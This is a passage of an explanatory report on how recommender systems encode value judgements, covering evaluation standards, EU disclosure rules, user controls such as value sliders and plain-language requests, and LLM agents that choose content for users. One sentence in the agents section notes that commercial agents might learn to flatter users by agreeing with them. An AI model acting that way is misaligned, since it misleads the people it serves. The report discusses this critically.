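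The indicators come from established research, so a team doesn't have to invent its own questions. But some describe whole countries, and a change to a feed's sadness penalty is unlikely to affect national life satisfaction. The standard lets teams adapt indicators, although an adapted question may need testing again. It also covers so many areas that a team could track many indicators without deciding which matters most when two conflict. Schiff and colleagues illustrate the standard with hypothetical cases about self-driving cars and healthcare robots, which can't show whether it improves real products.

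### Multistakeholder evaluation

A team that measures only what happens to viewers may overlook the people who make the videos, or a family affected by what someone watches. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes how to evaluate a recommender from the perspective of everyone it affects. Evaluators identify the affected groups, ask what each values, turn the answers into metrics and, if necessary, combine the metrics into an overall score. They also ask the people each metric concerns whether it reflects their goals, which directly tests its content validity.

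For example, a musician may want a streaming service to help build an audience. Burke and colleagues suggest dividing the number of new listeners who play a recommended song to the end by the size of the musician's existing audience. If 50 new listeners finish the song, a singer with 100 fans scores 0.5 and a star with a million scores 0.00005. A low score may not matter to the star, but it would be useful information for the singer.

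The resulting record covers each group, its values and the reasons for each metric. However, Burke and colleagues use hypothetical examples and leave aside how an evaluation should change a system's design. They also cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would help.

### The NORMalize workshops

The NORMalize workshops give researchers a place to discuss the norms behind recommenders. The first took place in Singapore in September 2023, alongside the field's main conference. The workshops produce papers and arguments, not records of particular products. One paper from the first workshop, *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems* (Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2023), points out that many commercial recommenders follow an implicit norm of maximising profit. It calls for research on ways to tell users what a recommender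 is optimising.

The workshops may have influenced researchers more than products. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) credit the workshops with encouraging the field to rethink evaluation, but find that standard practice has changed little despite repeated calls for reform. They report that reviewers have objected to studies of people because the studies didn't improve an algorithm. Researchers have also lacked tools. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) presents software for evaluating recommenders against societal values, and notes that nobody had yet proposed a complete process for doing so.

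### What platforms must disclose in the EU

The Digital Services Act makes some documentation compulsory. Online platforms, except small companies, must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

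Very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and consider how their recommenders contribute. An independent auditor checks whether they comply. The platforms must then publish the results of the assessment, the measures they took to reduce the risks and the auditor's report, although they may remove confidential information.

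A list of parameters can be accurate and still hide the judgement behind it. Suppose a platform writes: "We consider how long you are likely to watch a video, whether you may like or share it, and whether it deals with a sensitive topic." This would be true whether the sadness penalty were 1 or 3, yet in the worked example at the start of this report, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves the comedy clip into first place, ahead of the essay on grief. Spotify's explanation of its recommendations, which Burke and colleagues quote, is unusually frank in admitting that "commercial considerations" may influence them, but listeners can't tell from it how often a cheaper song replaces a better one.

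Readers who knew the exact penalty still wouldn't know why the company chose it. The company might set a penalty of 3 because it believes sad videos harm viewers, or because advertisers dislike appearing beside them. The duty to give reasons should help, but a platform could answer that it gives most weight to whatever best predicts "a valuable experience", without saying what it thinks makes an experience valuable. The risk reports can be similarly vague, as with TikTok's phrase "mental health narratives". Readers can learn more from the written rules for chat assistants, because these define unhealthy reliance and readers can disagree with the definition.

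### When documentation becomes a formality

A company can complete an assessment without acting on the problems it finds. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes an assessment of Zenith, a chatbot that offers tarot readings, relationship advice and help with stress. Researchers ran workshops in which 28 students tried out its personas. The students raised concerns about privacy, emotional dependency and weak safeguards for users in crisis, but the company treated the workshops mainly as user testing. It concentrated on refining the personas and planned to keep users coming back by letting them unlock new ones over time.

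The product manager still found the assessment useful. Colleagues had dismissed earlier warnings in the rush to make money, and the manager described the written findings as "empowering as leverage in internal discussions". This is one person's view of one product, and the company's priorities didn't change. The case suggests that a written record can help someone who already wants to act argue for change, but can't replace the authority to make it.

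Companies also have a reason to keep their records vague, because a frank record can be used as evidence against them, as TikTok's internal category of "objective harmful usage" was. A lawyer may therefore advise a team not to write down which users its assumptions are likely to be wrong about.

A team can make a record harder to ignore by deciding in advance what would make them change the design. In the invented record above, a fall of 0.3 in one group's answers triggers an early review. The team could also commit to removing the penalty until the review is complete. Gilbert and colleagues suggest giving a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit. For the feed, this group could be a panel of bereaved viewers. Auditors could also compare the log with the feed's actual weights. If reviewers have recorded the same problem three times and the penalty has never changed,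 the company should have to explain why.

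## Letting users set the standard

A panel of bereaved viewers could force a company to review its penalty on sad videos, but the new penalty would still apply to everyone. A platform could instead let each viewer decide how much sadness she sees. Companies have long said they want this. Frantz (2015), in *Updated Controls for News Feed*, told Facebook users that "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you". A year later, Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) explained that hiding someone's story "signals that you're less interested" in hearing from that person. The first statement gives the user authority over her feed, while the second treats her instruction as evidence for the company to weigh. Current controls differ mainly in which of these two roles they give the user's instructions.

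### Surveys and topic controls

The easiest way to consult users is to ask them about what they have just seen. *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* (Benton, 2021) reports that Facebook said it would make more use of such feedback in ranking. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube's Cristos Goodrow explains that some viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and that YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most people don't answer, so the company trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given.

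A survey adds a term to the value model, such as 5 × P(four stars or more). Users supply the answers, but the company chooses the question, the cut-off and the weight. If a woman gives a video essay on grief three stars because it was hard to watch, her rating counts against it without her knowing. If she never answers, the software estimates her rating from the answers of people who behave like her.

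Topic controls let users adjust their own feeds. Facebook's Your Algorithm lists the interests it has inferred from users' activity and lets them add or remove topics. Such controls can have little effect. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla studied the YouTube recommendations of more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube may have improved its buttons since then, but users can't easily check.

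### Instructions in the user's own words

Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that in October 2026 Facebook began letting users type plain-language requests into a chatbot prompt, for both the main feed and short videos. Users can ask for a combination that no menu offers, such as essays about losing a parent but no videos filmed in hospitals. After they press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked.

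Software then has to turn the user's request into a ranking. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes an early method. Researchers gave a language model a user's stated preferences and an article, then asked for the probability that the user would be interested. A feed could use this number instead of a prediction based on clicks. The researchers also told the model to make its best guess if it was uncertain, so a vague request would still produce a precise-looking number.

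Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals when ranking Facebook content, according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when someone adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. That may suit a passing interest, but a user who expects a lasting change needs to know when the extra weight ends.

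### Ranking by chosen values

Someone may care more about the values a post expresses than about its topic. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 78 values that people can turn up or down. The researchers collected 145 values from six existing lists, including one by Stray and colleagues. They removed those that software couldn't detect in a single post and merged those that usually appeared together.

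Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a person's feed on X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results. In an invented example, a woman in mourning gives "Care, compassion, empathy" a weight of 1, "Wisdom" 0.5 and "Cheerful" −0.5.

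| Post | Care | Wisdom | Cheerful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a dead father | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Funny story from a funeral | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Comedy clip | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If she later changes "Cheerful" to 1, the funny story moves to first place with 3 points, ahead of the letter with 2.5 and the clip with 2. In doing so, she makes the judgement that TikTok makes for its users when it limits sad videos.

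Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried a single list of values and then the full library of 78, and 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment, they randomly gave 257 American users of X either the library or one of the six lists, and let them adjust their feeds for ten minutes. People with the library used about half of its values on average. With nearly 40 weights in the sum, few people could predict what moving one slider would do.

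The experiment also shows how the choice of values on offer affects what people seem to want. People who had only the list containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that the second group could express themselves more precisely, through values such as "Tolerance". That group may also have paid less attention to each of the 78 values. Either way, a company can't treat the 0.50 as a measure of how much its users care about equality.

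The full library covered only 55 of the 84 answers in which people named values missing from a single list. It lacked wealth and "queerness", among others. It also has no setting for variety, which the researchers excluded because it can't be seen in a single post. The extension can only reorder posts that X has already selected, partly for engagement, and ten minutes is too short to show whether anyone was better off. Still, the study shows that people can use such controls and want different things from them.

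### Agents that choose on the user's behalf

A more ambitious proposal would take the choice of posts away from the platform. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommenders rely on surveillance, concentrate power and compromise users' agency. They propose that language-model agents find content for people instead. A later version of their paper, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024), points out that these models can judge content by detailed criteria, discuss preferences with users and explain what they have inferred.

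Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians". A conventional recommender learns what someone likes from that person's behaviour and from millions of other people's. A guardian would ask about the person's values, read the available posts and pick the ones that fit. Because it wouldn't need behavioural data, someone other than the platform could run it. Lazar expects the major platforms to block such agents, so they may work best on social networks with open protocols.

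An agent would still have to interpret what people tell it. If a woman asks for help coping with her father's death, the agent could offer essays on grief or an evening of comedy, and the way its developers trained it would influence which it chose. Conversation can also reveal more than clicks do, so an agent on a company's servers could increase surveillance. Commercial agents might also learn to please their users, because more than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the assistant that agreed with them.

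### Switching personalisation off

Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2026 that lets people refuse algorithmic ranking. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose as their default an algorithm-driven feed or one limited to accounts they follow, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). This goes further than the EU's rule on offering a version without profiling, because everyone is asked to choose, including people who never open their settings.

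A following-only feed has its own standard. If it shows the newest posts first, it favours whoever posts most often. The bereaved woman would stop seeing comedy the software picked to cheer her up, but she would also miss essays by writers she didn't know to follow. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), the health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomed the plan as protection against misleading health claims. The plan will help less if the claims come from an influencer the user follows.

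An American experiment shows some of the likely effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The participants hadn't chosen this feed, so people who ask for one may respond differently.

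### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner asks what a system should do when someone requests one thing and then does another. Every control that works alongside personalisation raises this question. Trattner imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness.

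Suppose this person asks on 1 March not to be shown cancer videos for a month. On 10 March a colleague sends him one, and he watches all of it.

| Rule | What the feed does next | Normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction wins | Leaves cancer videos out until the month is over | A decision he made in advance has authority over what he does later |
| The behaviour wins | Starts recommending cancer videos again | His latest actions are the best guide to what is good for him |
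| The system asks | Asks whether he still wants the pause | His answer now has authority, and getting it is worth interrupting him |

The first rule serves him badly if his friend has fallen ill after all and he now wants to learn more, and the second does if he watched out of fear. His behaviour can't show which it was. Asking him seems to avoid both mistakes, but he may not be in the best state to answer just after watching a frightening video, and the question itself reminds him of the illness. If he ignores it, the software has to use one of the other two rules.

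A platform can also mix the rules without telling anyone. Suppose a cancer video scores 3.6 points on expected viewing and the best alternative scores 1.2. The man's month-long request takes 3 points off cancer videos at first, but this penalty shrinks steadily, halving every week. On the first day the cancer video scores 0.6 and is not shown. After a little more than two days, the penalty falls below 2.4 points and the cancer video ranks first again.

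Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour, provided the platform says so. The platform should also explain what it will show instead. This rule is safer than it first appears, because pausing recommendations needn't hide cancer videos from someone who searches for them. If the man changes his mind, he can search or cancel the pause, whereas a feed could override his choice without any sign to him. Trattner also wants researchers to test whether excluded topics return early, which outsiders could do with test accounts.

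### The work of steering a feed

If a platform responds only to behaviour, users can still try to train it by skipping what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. Shirali uses Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user whose patient side decides whether to accept a suggestion and whose impulsive side determines how long she stays, and adds a platform that learns from what the user accepts and tries to maximise engagement.

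One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. In invented numbers, each calm suggestion is worth 10 to her and keeps her listening for three songs, while each suggestion of the singer is worth 8 and keeps her listening for six. Most other users do prefer the singer, so the service starts by suggesting the singer to her.

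If she always accepts, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time, but the service learns what kind of listener she is and offers calm music from then on. Over five suggestions, accepting brings 5 × 8 = 40, and refusing brings 0 + 4 × 10 = 40. She therefore gains from refusing only if she looks more than five suggestions ahead. In general, this critical horizon is

value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

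If the user valued the singer's songs at 9, she would stop accepting the platform's suggestions only if she looked more than ten suggestions ahead. A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting them, and the platform in effect trains her. Shirali calls this critical horizon the burden of alignment.

A small button can reduce this burden. Suppose clicking it takes 1 unit of effort. She can now click and still accept just under half of the singer's suggestions, so the first round gives her about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing. The break-even point falls from 5 suggestions to 3.5. The service switches to calm music because half of a six-song session is no better for the service than a full session of three. In this model, the button lets the service identify her, but she still has to turn down some of the suggestions that tempt her.

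The result is a strong argument for explicit signals that take users little effort to give. The European Commission also wants TikTok to respect such signals more. But the model assumes that the woman knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the service knows how each type of user behaves. Real users also have to guess whether a refusal has had any effect. Shirali notes that the same woman may want the singer all evening when she is relaxing, so a permanent instruction could be as unhelpful as none.

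### When the best recommendation is none

A recommender can also leave the choice to users when its suggestion isn't likely enough to improve on what they would choose themselves. Uğurel and Yabe propose two rules for software that suggests places to go, where a bad suggestion means a wasted journey. The first allows a recommendation only if the probability that the outing will be worth the trip is above a threshold. The second allows it only if the person's expected regret, compared with the best available alternative, is small enough. If nothing passes, the software makes no suggestion.

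They tested the rules on 250 simulated people in an invented city. The recommenders learned from 59 days of outings, and the researchers compared results on the 60th. In the table, the "ideal recommender" knows everyone's true preferences.

| Policy | Average net utility | Outings not worth the trip | People worse off than if they had chosen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
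| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule (threshold 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Ideal recommender | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender left almost as many people worse off as it helped (43.8%). The probability rule made no suggestion on 62% of occasions and the regret rule on 45%, and people did better with either rule. Uğurel and Yabe say that their rules close about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary and ideal recommenders, but by the figures in the table, the better rule closes 53%. A very strict rule doesn't help, because it stops all suggestions, including the good ones.

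The researchers assigned exact utilities to the simulated people. A real service would have to estimate each person's utilities, and what they would otherwise have done. This is especially hard for a video feed, which rarely has data on whether the user would otherwise be doing something better, such as sleeping, or something worse, such as arguing with a flatmate. Choosing the threshold is also a value judgement, because at 0.6 the software may suggest an outing with a 40% chance of wasting the user's time. A service could let users choose it themselves, since a parent with one free evening a month might want near-certainty, while someone new in town might accept worse odds.

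### Who is left without a say

Controls help only those who use them. Snap's chief executive told US senators in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its family supervision tools, when the app had around 20 million teenage users in the country. People may be keener to adjust their own feeds than to supervise their children's accounts, but a company can't assume that users who leave the default settings unchanged have consented to them. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults.

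A user's stated wish may also reflect social pressure. A girl whose classmates mock her body may ask her feed for workouts and diet advice, and her request looks the same as one from a girl who loves sport. Alexandria's users often turned up "Wisdom" and "Usefulness", perhaps partly because people feel they ought to want them. This is a reason to make requests easy to change in private, though not to ignore them.

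Children need protection that doesn't depend on their choices. The draft of Australia's law included a duty to protect under-18s from harmful content, such as material about eating disorders and bullying. The European Commission's voluntary guidelines on minors, which Trattner describes, combine protection with user control by recommending permanent resets and feedback that has lasting effects.

Adults in crisis are harder to provide for, because a platform often can't tell who they are and most have a right to decide for themselves. A platform could let people give instructions in advance, as some psychiatric patients do for their treatment. A man with bipolar disorder could ask his chat assistant, while he is well, to stop helping with grand plans if he begins writing to it all night. The assistant would follow his earlier instruction over his later one. He would have chosen that rule himself,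 but someone would still have to decide when it applies.

### Thick models of value and participatory design

Some researchers think these problems arise because the usual records of what people want contain too little information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a list of preferences mixes values with addiction, passing fads and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, the list doesn't show whether the reason is ambition or other people's expectations. Plain text can hold more detail, but it has no agreed structure for separating a value from a slogan.

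They propose "thick models of value", which also represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to the person's other values. In one of their examples, an assistant asks a user what she means by health and learns that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. A fitness app with this information might suggest dancing with friends instead of setting a step target.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of one method of this kind. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an assistant should answer divisive questions, including one about abortion. It helped them describe what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and they then judged which values were wiser. Afterwards, 89% said they felt well represented. This is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction with the process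 and doesn't test what happens when a product applies those values for a year.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They want models to distinguish what most people would accept as a legitimate value, such as love or responsibility, from a taste or an addiction, but most people can be wrong about a minority. Others might see a monk's silence or a gamer's devotion to a difficult game as a symptom, so the person concerned needs a way to contest the classification.

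Participatory design involves people earlier, while the designers are still deciding what the system should do. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers helped trade unions influence the computer systems employers were introducing. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a more recent case at a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would choose who gets a donation, and the system counted the models' outputs as votes on each delivery. Participants considered the process fairer, and it exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

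A company that runs a feed with a billion users can't gather most of the groups it affects in one room, as a charity can, so someone has to pick representatives and may leave out the people with the most unusual needs. Some people, such as night cleaners, may not have time for the meetings. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns that companies can also use consultation to make a finished decision look legitimate. Participants would be harder to ignore if they had a formal power, such as a veto over the default weight given to sad videos, and if the company paid them for their time.
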